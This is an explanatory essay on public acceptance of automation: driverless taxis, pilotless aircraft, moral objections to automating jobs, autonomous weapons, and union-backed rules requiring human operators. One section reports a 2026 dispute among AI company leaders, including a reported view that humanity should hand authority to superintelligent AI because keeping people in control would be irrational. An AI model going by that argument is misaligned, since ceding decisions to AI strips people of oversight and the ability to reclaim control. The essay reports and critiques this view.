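People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Among those who had ridden in one, 40 percent would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5 percent of everyone else.

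People who were already relaxed about driverless cars were presumably the most likely to try one, so riders' greater comfort doesn't show that a ride changes people's minds. Bishop's figures imply that about two-thirds of the Americans who would be very comfortable in a driverless car have never been in one. To test whether a ride has an effect, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group and survey everyone before and after.

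People may also start using a service without liking it. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that during 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while more of them considered using it. Some customers may choose a service for its convenience or price alone.

Opinion also varies widely between countries. In a 31-country study, Ipsos (2026) found that on average 36 percent of people expected to feel safe in a self-driving car and 36 percent expected to feel unsafe. The share who would feel safe was 45 percent in Asia Pacific and 41 percent in Latin America, while Europeans and North Americans were warier. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most uneasy of the eight, at 73 percent. Liu and colleagues worked in two Asian countries, so Europeans and Americans might well want a ratio higher than four or five.

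### Seeing a machine make a mistake

The jump in fear in 2018 fits a pattern that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called algorithm aversion. Their participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, judging from their applications. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. The model was more accurate than the people, but participants who had seen it make mistakes were less likely to choose it, and many rejected it even after seeing it outperform a person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes.

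Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people estimated things like a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then change their answer. They moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who made forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

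These results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. People may start with high expectations of a machine and lower them sharply once they see it fail. The task matters too. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not require attention to them as individuals. Driving requires little attention to passengers as individuals, so this finding suggests that most passengers should come to prefer the machine once they believe it drives better than a person.

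The public sees a biased sample of how self-driving cars drive, because a company's millions of uneventful trips go unnoticed while a serious crash makes the news. This gets worse as a fleet grows. At the same crash rate, a fleet ten times the size of Waymo's would have about 30 serious crashes over a period in which Waymo had three. The public could hear of more crashes even while the roads were getting safer.

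People may also judge a machine's crashes more harshly than a human driver's. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by a team that included Liu, in which people considered a crash involving a self-driving car more serious than an equivalent one involving an ordinary car. They also cite contrary evidence from Awad and colleagues, who found that when a human driver and an automated car both make mistakes, people blame the driver more than the car.

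A small amount of control can reduce algorithm aversion. In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more likely to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. They chose it almost as often when they could change the forecasts only slightly as when they could change them a lot. This may be part of why three-quarters of Americans want to be able to take over a self-driving car. Small adjustments did little damage in the forecasting experiments, but a person who suddenly grabs the steering wheel could cause a serious accident.

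### Would passengers fly without a pilot?

Nobody can yet buy a ticket for an airliner without pilots, so surveys measure what people imagine they would do. In 2017 the bank UBS asked about 8,000 people whether they would take a pilotless flight; 17 percent said they were likely to, and 54 percent said they were unlikely to. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), a study from Kingston University London, surveyed 312 passengers and found that 23 percent would definitely or probably board a pilotless plane, while 61 percent were unlikely or very unlikely to.

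The increase from 17 to 23 percent does not show that people became more willing, because the later survey had fewer undecided respondents and also found more people unwilling. Among those who took a side, 24 percent were willing in the UBS survey and 27 percent in the Kingston one. The Kingston researchers also recruited through social media, and 93 percent of their respondents were between 18 and 34. Younger people tend to be more open to such machines. In a survey of British drivers described by TransportXtra, 16 percent of those aged 25 to 34 would definitely not ride in a self-driving car, compared with 46 percent of those over 65. A representative sample of air passengers would therefore probably be less willing than the Kingston group.

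The Kingston survey asked passengers how likely they would be to fly on a pilotless aircraft if such aircraft had a better safety record than those with pilots. Under that assumption, willingness rose from 23 to 78 percent, with 47 percent likely to fly on one and 31 percent highly likely. Most of the refusal in this group is performance-based resistance, meaning opposition that fades when the machine turns out to be better or cheaper. The 19 percent who would still be unlikely or highly unlikely to fly on one may include people whom no safety record would persuade.

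The supposition also takes for granted that pilotless airliners are as safe as piloted ones, which would be the hardest thing to establish. If airliners with pilots have one fatal accident in five million flights, the rule of three calls for 15 million pilotless flights without one. A thousand cargo aircraft making three flights a day would take almost 14 years to complete them. Even then, passengers might not believe the figures, just as the students in Liu and colleagues' study trusted a self-driving car less when they read that it was equally safe.

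These surveys may also overstate how many people would refuse, because they usually describe a choice with no price, destination or inconvenient alternative. A YouGov poll of 1,002 US adults found that 53 percent rejected driverless taxis under any circumstances, and that 78 percent would choose a human driver if price and convenience were equal. Neither answer shows what those people would do late at night if the driverless taxi were cheaper and five minutes closer. The Koreans and Chinese who found the risk of ordinary driving unacceptable still use the roads because they need to travel.

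Surveys can also overstate how many people would board a pilotless aircraft, because saying yes to an interviewer commits no one to flying, and some who say it might change their minds at the gate. Even if most passengers were willing, an airline that lost a fifth of them to competitors that still had pilots could easily lose more in fares than it saved on crew.

### Lifts and driverless metros

Lifts are the usual example of a machine that people once refused to ride without an operator and now ride without thinking about it. In the popular version of the story, the refusal lasted until September 1945, when a strike by New York's lift operators stranded office workers and convinced everyone that automatic lifts were needed.

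The strike closed many of the city's tall buildings for several days, but it did not end passengers' refusal by itself. Manufacturers had been selling push-button lifts for houses and small apartment buildings since the 1890s, so some people had been riding without an operator for half a century. Large office buildings kept their operators partly because somebody had to coordinate a row of lifts during the morning rush, and automatic systems that did this well spread only around 1950. Operators were still numerous enough that year for the US census to list them as an occupation. The economist James Bessen (2016) found that, of about 270 occupations on that list, theirs was the only one that automation had since eliminated, and the elimination took decades.

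The strike probably affected building owners more than passengers, because owners learned from it how much depending on operators could cost them. Some passengers do seem to have been nervous, since manufacturers fitted the new lifts with emergency telephones and stop buttons and advertised their safety. The change therefore involved inability, cost and public refusal, but the story of the strike includes only the refusal.

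People accepted driverless metros faster. Lille, in France, opened one in 1983, and by 2018 cities around the world had more than 1,000 kilometres of fully automatic metro line. Paris converted its oldest line, which dates from 1900, and had removed the last drivers from it by the end of 2012. Passengers on an automatic line can't choose a train with a driver, so their use of the line is weak evidence that they prefer driverless trains, but it does suggest that any remaining unease was too mild to keep them away.

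Lifts and metros are a poor guide to aircraft. They run on fixed tracks behind doors that keep people out of the way, and they can usually deal with a fault by stopping, which an aircraft in flight can't do. Many driverless metros also keep staff nearby. On London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, computers drive the trains, but an attendant rides on each one to check the doors, help passengers and drive if the automation fails.

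## Objections that better performance does not remove

Some passengers in the Kingston survey who would avoid even a safer pilotless aircraft may object to flying without a pilot on any terms. That would be principle-based resistance, which remains however well the machine performs. By contrast, a company can win over people who want a much safer self-driving car by building one.

### Occupations that people would keep for people

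Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate the two kinds of resistance across the US labour market in *Performance or Principle* (2025). According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it was then and again for an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Opposition that disappeared in the second rating was performance-based.

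The public supported automating 30 percent of occupations with the AI of the time, and 58 percent with better and cheaper AI. Friis and Riley class 12 percent of occupations, or about 113, as off limits because people find automating them morally repugnant, according to the abstract of their paper reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog. UE Poznań's *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that 94 to 96 percent of respondents endorsed AI as a tool to support human work.

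Friis and Riley developed a scale of moral repugnance, which they define as the belief that using AI in a role is wrong in itself, whatever the benefits. The scale covers concerns about human dignity, betrayal and things that people should never do. Roth's post lists ten of the scores.

| High repugnance | Score (1 to 7) | Low repugnance | Score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
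| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Repugnance scores do not rise with the difficulty of the work. Biostatisticians train for years, but people find automating their job hardly more repugnant than automating a switchboard operator's.

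Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance to automation comes from doubts about performance. Their percentages support a weaker claim, because the 58 percent of occupations that people would automate with a better and cheaper AI includes the 30 percent they would automate already. Of the other 70 percent, people supported automating two-fifths (28 percent of all occupations) once the AI was better and cheaper. They found automation repugnant in another 12 percent. In the remaining 30 percent, they did not support automation even by a better and cheaper AI, but did not find it repugnant enough to rule out. They may have been worried about lost jobs, or they may have become less opposed without going as far as supporting it.

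The results for single occupations are also imprecise, because each occupation received only about 25 of the 23,570 ratings. If 15 of 25 people support automating a job, support in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. The sample is large enough to show a difference between clergy and file clerks, but too small to reliably rank clergy above therapists.

A larger problem is that participants had to imagine the better machine, and some probably rated the AI they knew instead. Filing documents better than a clerk is fairly easy to define, but people may disagree about what would make a machine a better priest. A parent who can't find affordable childcare might choose differently from one answering a questionnaire. Automating an occupation also sounds like replacing everyone in it, and a person could oppose that for therapists but still discuss a personal problem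 with a chatbot.

Even sincere repugnance can fade for reasons other than performance. Roth has collected historical examples, including life insurance, which many Americans in the early nineteenth century considered an immoral bet on a death. Accepted practices can also become repugnant, as indentured servitude did. An objection that no improvement in the machine would remove can therefore still disappear within a few generations.

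If the objections last, they will protect some workers more than others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and disproportionately employ White and female workers. Cashiers get little of this protection, because public acceptance of automating their work is ahead of the technology.

### Answerability, understanding and attention

Philosophers and lawyers have tried to explain why a person should make certain decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. One argument is that people have a right to have such decisions made by somebody who can give reasons, hear objections and accept blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Its programmers might not have been able to foresee the act, its commander did not choose it, and punishing the machine would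 be meaningless.

An organisation can still answer for a machine it decided to use. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government used automated income averaging to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, often wrongly. In 2023 a royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name. But they answered for the scheme as a whole, years too late for a recipient who had needed someone to explain and correct one letter. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason to give people someone they can reach than to have a person make every decision.

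Another argument is that a machine cannot understand what it takes from a person. A judge who sentences someone to ten years in prison knows roughly what ten years of a life are worth. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines have neither morality nor mortality and should not have power over life and death.

If understanding loss makes judges more careful or merciful, this is an argument about performance, and researchers can check whether human judges are more merciful. If understanding matters even when the decision would be the same, the objection is one of principle, but it also applies to weapons that armies already use. An artillery crew may never learn whom its shells killed. Anyone who accepts artillery presumably thinks it is enough that an officer understood what the order meant, and the same could be true of an officer who launches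 an autonomous weapon. The argument also assumes that no machine will ever understand loss, which nobody has established.

Some services, such as therapy and religious care, consist partly of a person's attention, which better software does not supply. Similarly, spectators watch sport to see what people can do. A machine that replaced the person in these cases would provide a different service. But this is no reason to stop others from choosing the machine, and someone who is ashamed of a problem may prefer to describe it to software. Childcare is a harder case because the child does not make the choice.

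### When the human decision is worse

The best reply to all these arguments is that a bad human decision also wrongs its victim. Suppose a tribunal decides 10,000 disability claims a year. Its judges wrongly reject 8 percent of them, and a machine would wrongly reject 5 percent. Keeping the judges means that 300 more people a year lose money they are entitled to. They may take little comfort in knowing that a person made the mistake.

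Defenders of human judgement can answer that some rights hold even when overriding them would produce better results overall. For example, a court may not convict a defendant without a trial, even if police files are right more often than juries. But the 300 claimants also have rights, including a right to what the law promises them, so appealing to rights doesn't settle which arrangement treats people better.

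Different human judges make different mistakes, while a single program may reject everyone with the same unusual work history. A group that loses every time has a stronger complaint than people who lose at random. But this objection is about how the program performs, so its makers could in principle meet it. Once found, such an error is also easier to correct in one program than in a hundred judges.

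The tribunal could also let the machine approve claims and send every rejection it proposes to a judge, who would hear the claimant before deciding. Claimants would then have somebody to answer for a refusal, and the judges would correct some of the machine's mistakes, but only if they considered each case afresh. Hearings where judges signed whatever the machine proposed would only add delay.

The weight this principle deserves seems to depend on how much more accurate the AI is. Many people might accept three extra errors in a hundred to have a human judge, but far fewer would accept thirty. Someone who would choose the AI at thirty has a strong preference for a person rather than an absolute objection to AI. Friis and Riley could not tell these attitudes apart because they described only one level of improvement in the AI.

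### Whether people think machine decisions are fair

Administrative law judges, who decide disputes such as those over welfare benefits, have a repugnance score close to that of therapists. The score may reflect a belief that machines would judge badly. Researchers can test this by describing the same decision to all participants and varying only whether a person or a machine made it.

In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, Lee (2018) found that participants thought an algorithm was as fair as a manager when assigning or scheduling work, but less fair when hiring or evaluating employees. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) found that participants were reluctant to let machines make legal, medical and military decisions, even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they believed machines cannot fully think or feel. They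 were more willing to let a machine advise than decide.

Other results are more favourable to machines. In a Dutch experiment (Araujo et al., 2020), participants often rated AI decisions at least as highly as those of human experts, including in justice and health. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that people considered proceedings under a human judge fairer, but that the gap narrowed when the AI judge offered a hearing and a decision they could understand. Some of the apparent preference for a human judge may therefore be a preference for a good procedure.

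Neither Lee nor Bigman and Gray fully tested whether people consider an algorithm less fair than a person when both are equally accurate. People who see a manager and an algorithm make the same decision, or who see the algorithm produce one good outcome, may still suspect that it is wrong more often in other cases. A better experiment would tell participants that a judge and a machine each make 5 mistakes in 100 cases, check that they believe it, and then ask how fair each is. If participants still rated the machine as less fair, that would be good evidence that they object on principle.

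People are also more open to AI checking that others follow moral rules than to AI making moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 people in which the average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding. When participants explained their answers, 35 percent of those considering the checking role mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent of those considering decisions. A welfare office might therefore meet less resistance if it used software to check its officials' decisions than if it replaced the officials.

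The presence of a human reviewer may also matter. Participants in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) gave an acceptability rating of 2.73 to AI that hires people "without human review" and 3.64 to AI that evaluates employees and decides on promotions. The second description did not rule out human review, but the two jobs also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that a reviewer makes a difference.

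### Autonomous weapons

The UN describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. The table shortens the descriptions participants read.

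| | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| AI supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| A person stays involved | Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| AI acts alone | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units |

Killing without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but only Britain's average rating, 3.89, fell below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale. In the other eight countries, people on average leaned slightly towards finding it appropriate.

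The survey's wording probably raised support, since participants read about a "defense system" that attacks "enemy units on the battlefield", with no mention of civilians. Around the start of 2021, Ipsos polled 28 countries for the campaign Stop Killer Robots and asked about weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. In that poll, 61 percent were opposed, and two-thirds of the opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may also have changed some minds between the two surveys.

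Jungherr and colleagues also measured objections of principle, asking for example whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who objected more strongly were less favourable to the system that kills by itself, but supported military AI overall about as much as others did. Even for that system, a general belief that AI benefits society predicted people's answers about four times as strongly as these objections did. Many people who agree with the principle apparently don't apply it to every case. Those who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military uses, perhaps because they expected rival countries to have the technology too.

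The reply about bad human decisions is especially strong here. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war better than soldiers, because they would not act out of fear or revenge and could hold their fire even when that put them at risk. If he is right, insisting on a human decision could kill civilians. But deaths depend on the number of attacks as well as on the care taken in each. Suppose 100 attacks directed by people kill ten civilians, and 100 by machines kill five. If the machines allow three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise from ten to fifteen. The concern is realistic, since Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in 2026.

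Governments have not agreed on a rule for autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a November meeting in Geneva of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement. The parties gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

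Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, although Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided over the meeting, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

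Campaigners object to autonomous weapons both on principle and because they expect them to cause harm. The Red Cross wants "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians exposed. A weapon that reliably spared civilians would remove much of the concern about harm, but a person still would not be in control.

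### Nuclear launch

In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that on 4 December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control. All nine states that have or probably have such weapons boycotted the conference, so the appeal binds none of them.

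A person could insist on human control of nuclear launches without objecting to automation in principle. By the statistical rule of three, a machine would need a long record of correct launch decisions to show that it rarely makes a wrong one, and nobody can collect that record. Simulations help only if they resemble a real crisis, which is hard to know in advance. Keeping a person in the decision has few drawbacks besides a delay of minutes, though those minutes may matter greatly to a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike.

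### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios, citing people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, that some employees of the AI company think humanity will hand over authority to such systems and in many cases should. Supporters compare the handover to self-driving cars. They argue that once the evidence shows that AI prevents disasters or cures disease better than people do, keeping people in control becomes irrational or even unethical.

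Rival executives objected in public, though without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek) that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

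Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions than AI. After the Axios report, he wrote that it was "absurd to suggest" he wanted to surrender human free will, and argued that gains in efficiency or security could never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talked about human control without changing much about what they build. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its reporting, and Anthropic said that it trains its model Claude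 not to undermine human oversight. These AI companies compete with one another and sell products that automate work.

Amodei's statement about self-determination and Wang's objection to a handover both rest on principle, and would apply even if a machine governed better than any elected government. The supporters whom Mills describes rely on performance instead, but their comparison with cars is weaker than it seems. A society can't test handing over its government thousands of times, the way Waymo could drive millions of miles and count its crashes. People who had given up control might also be unable to recover it, whereas passengers can go back to human drivers.

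Amodei distinguishes between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is reasonable for a single task, but many delegated tasks can add up to something like government. If AI systems separately decided who received a loan, a job and medical treatment, they would hold a great deal of power over people's lives that no one had voted to give them. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people, perhaps according to human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his November post did not address his earlier remarks, so it is unclear whether he would count distributing resources as a task or as government.

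## How refusal becomes a legal requirement for a person

Public unease and moral objections keep a person in an automated system only if somebody with power over its operator acts on them. In American disputes over driverless taxis, this has usually taken four steps: a crash, a breakdown or a threat to jobs gives people a grievance; an organised group, often a union, takes it up; legislators or regulators draft a rule; and the rule defines a job for a person, such as sitting in the car or coming to move it when it blocks a fire engine.

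Where the law already requires a driver, opponents of driverless cars only have to stop the law from changing. Massachusetts allows companies to test self-driving cars but requires a licensed person inside each one, WOKV reported in May 2026. Companies need a new law to remove that person, and if their bill fails, the requirement that unions want to keep stays in place.

### Driverless taxis in 2025 and 2026

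In the summer of 2025, Waymo mapped Boston's streets using human-driven cars. On 24 July, the city council questioned the company for four hours. In *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*, Timothy Lee (2025) describes near-unanimous hostility, much of it about jobs. One councillor objected to Waymo calling its software a "driver". The next day another councillor, Erin Murphy, announced legislation that would require a "human safety operator" in every autonomous vehicle.

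The draft ordinance would also have required the city to study the effects on traffic and employment before allowing any driverless service. An advisory committee with seats for four named labour organisations would then have advised the mayor on whether to allow the cars (Reason, *Driverless Cars*, 2025). Even with a permit, each car would have needed an operator who could intervene (Bloomberg Law, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025). In October 2025 the chair of the committee reviewing the ordinance said it needed more work (Claims Journal, 2025), and councillors postponed the vote.

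The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, backed a Massachusetts bill to require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. The Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* reports that the state's police association and the App Drivers Union also supported it. A rival bill would have legalised driverless cars and stopped cities from banning them.

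New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to let companies apply to run driverless taxis outside New York City. She withdrew the plan on 19 February after talks with "stakeholders, including in the legislature", according to Bloomberg Law's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). On 31 March New York City let its own trial of eight Waymo cars expire. Those cars always had a specialist behind the wheel, so New York never had a driverless service to close. Zipper (2026) wrote in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* that the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, did not seem eager to revive the trial.

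That spring, the governor of Massachusetts dropped from an economic development bill a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the Boston Globe, attributes this to a meeting between labour leaders and the state's economic development secretary. In May, Massachusetts became the first state to recognise a union of ride-hailing drivers (PBS News, *Uber, Lyft drivers in Massachusetts certify first statewide ride-hailing union*, 2026).

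By then, bills to allow more driverless cars had stalled in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) credits labour groups with blocking proposals by raising concerns about jobs, safety and local control.

Minneapolis went further than Boston. Minnesota had no state law on autonomous cars, and legislators had failed to agree on one that spring. In September four councillors proposed that every driverless taxi carry a licensed monitor, paid at least the minimum wage, with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. The council passed the ordinance, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. A spokesperson called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would invite the state to overrule the city (Kelley, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*,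 2026). On 15 October seven councillors voted to override the veto, two fewer than needed (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Boston ordinance | Require an operator in each car | Vote postponed, October 2025 |
| Massachusetts union-backed bill | Require an operator in each vehicle | Before the legislature in 2025, with no reported passage |
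| Massachusetts governor's provision | Allow driverless taxis | Dropped, spring 2026 |
| New York governor's plan | Allow driverless taxis outside New York City | Withdrawn, February 2026 |
| New York City trial | Test eight cars | Expired, March 2026 |
| Bills in at least eight states | Allow wider use of driverless cars | Stalled by May 2026 |
| Minneapolis ordinance | Require a monitor in each car | Vetoed; override failed, October 2026 |
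| Illinois bill | Create a pilot programme | Stalled, November 2026 |
| California SB 1246 | Set rules for remote drivers and emergency response | Signed, September 2026; takes effect July 2028 |

The Illinois entry comes from *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026). Unions and their allies were much more successful at blocking permission for driverless cars than at passing new requirements for a person inside them. None of the proposals to require an operator in every taxi had become law when last reported.

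### California's rules for remote staff

California already had driverless taxis, so its legislators debated the role of people outside the car. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles. Some blocked emergency vehicles, and emergency staff who called for help waited on hold for up to 53 minutes. The state branch of SEIU, a large service workers' union, sponsored SB 1246 in response to this and similar incidents.

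The bill first required at least one remote worker for every three taxis. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), shows that these workers also had to be in the United States and hold California driving licences. A technician had to reach any incident within ten minutes. Companies replied that some stretches of California highway have more than 60 miles between exits. Legislators later relaxed the ratio to one worker for every five taxis and the deadline to 20 minutes in at least 90 percent of cases, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*.

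If a remote worker costs $30 an hour, one worker for every three taxis adds $10 an hour to the cost of running each taxi, and one for every five adds $6. Senator Dave Cortese, the bill's author, says remote operators currently look after dozens of vehicles at a time. One for every forty would add 75 cents. The bill's original ratio of one to three would have required a third as much labour as putting a driver in each car, even if the cars hardly ever needed help. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio was unrelated to how often cars need assistance.

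That objection is sound on an ordinary day but weaker in an event like the power cut. If 1,500 cars stop at once and each needs five minutes of a remote worker's time, 500 workers, or one for every three cars, can clear them in 15 minutes. With one worker for every forty cars, it takes more than three hours. Another version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, addressed this without a ratio by requiring enough communications capacity for the largest number of cars that might need remote help at once.

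Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 30 September 2026. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, from San Francisco's transport authority (SFCTA), explains that companies must send a technician when emergency officials ask for one and must let officials shut down or move a car remotely. A company can be fined up to $10,000 if its car blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after such a request. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a US licence.

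Neither that summary nor the one in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, includes a staffing ratio, and both apply the location rule only to remote drivers. Limiting the rule to drivers could matter a great deal to Waymo, which has used remote staff in the Philippines. The company told Congress that these workers advise the car but do not steer it. California's motor vehicle department distinguishes remote drivers from remote assistants, and if the new law does too, Waymo could keep its assistants abroad.

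### Jobs, fire engines and crash records

Unions mainly fear job losses. Darlene Lombos, a Boston labour leader, said that cars without operators would displace 70,000 app-based drivers in Massachusetts and tens of thousands of truck and delivery drivers, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Union pushes back against bill blocking municipalities from banning autonomous cars*. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that driverless taxis will have about 8 percent of the US ride-hailing market by 2030. Eight percent of the 70,000 drivers would be 5,600, but the loss might instead reach all of them as fewer trips and lower pay.

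Firefighters and city officials also complain that driverless cars get in the way of emergency crews. The San Francisco Fire Department reported more than 70 cases in 2023 in which driverless vehicles interfered with a fire or medical scene. In August 2025, a highway patrol officer near Redwood City needed about half an hour to get into and move a car stranded by a grass fire. Writing on behalf of California's cities, Conklin (2026) argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law did not require companies to send anyone, so local crews had to deal with such cars.

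Cities also want control over their own streets. In California that power belongs to the state, and San Francisco's supervisors have shown their frustration indirectly. In 2023 they unanimously refused Waymo permission for a 44-space employee car park, after a retired Teamster warned that the company might later use the site for automated deliveries. Companies and their supporters reply that a different rule in every city would make a regional service very hard to run.

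Waymo's main defence is its crash record, which is better than that of human drivers on the measures it publishes. Lee argues that a ban is therefore more likely to increase deaths than to prevent them. Supporters also say the cars help people who cannot drive and disabled passengers whom some human drivers refuse to carry. The United Spinal Association, which represents people with spinal cord injuries, joined the companies in opposing California's bill. But some disabled passengers need a person's help. A Teamster who drives patients to a Boston health centre told legislators that drivers there train for medical emergencies and that "you cannot automate that kind of care".

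These arguments support different rules. A fire crew needs somebody to move the car quickly, and a technician nearby or a remote shutdown could be enough. A passenger in a wheelchair may need an attendant on some trips but not on all of them. Only the argument about jobs supports requiring a paid person in every car, and a city could instead tax the rides to support or retrain drivers. Waymo's description of the Minneapolis ordinance as a "de facto ban" is reasonable, because paying for both the technology and a monitor in every car would remove most of the savings from driverless taxis.

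### Public opinion and organised interests

Supporters of these rules can point to polls. In the Pew survey described earlier, 71 percent of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car, and just over half of respondents to a YouGov poll ruled out driverless taxis altogether. Waymo's spokesperson complained that Boston would be banning the cars "based entirely on vibes", The Daily Upside reported, but those feelings were widely shared.

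But neither poll included a question about whether the law should require a paid operator in every car. People who would not ride in a driverless taxi may not object to others riding in one. Most Americans want to be able to take over a self-driving car themselves, but that is different from wanting a minimum-wage operator in the front seat. Pollsters would learn more by describing the rule and its likely effect on fares to residents of the city concerned, then asking whether they support it.

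Public unease has also failed to stop driverless taxis where opponents lacked power. Few residents of Los Angeles County consider these taxis safe from crashes, yet Waymo operates there. In Massachusetts, drivers had a union and met with a senior official. Mark Fagan of Harvard told the Boston Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". The comparison suggests that organisation matters at least as much as opinion, but it is not conclusive, because Massachusetts already required a person in the car and California did not.

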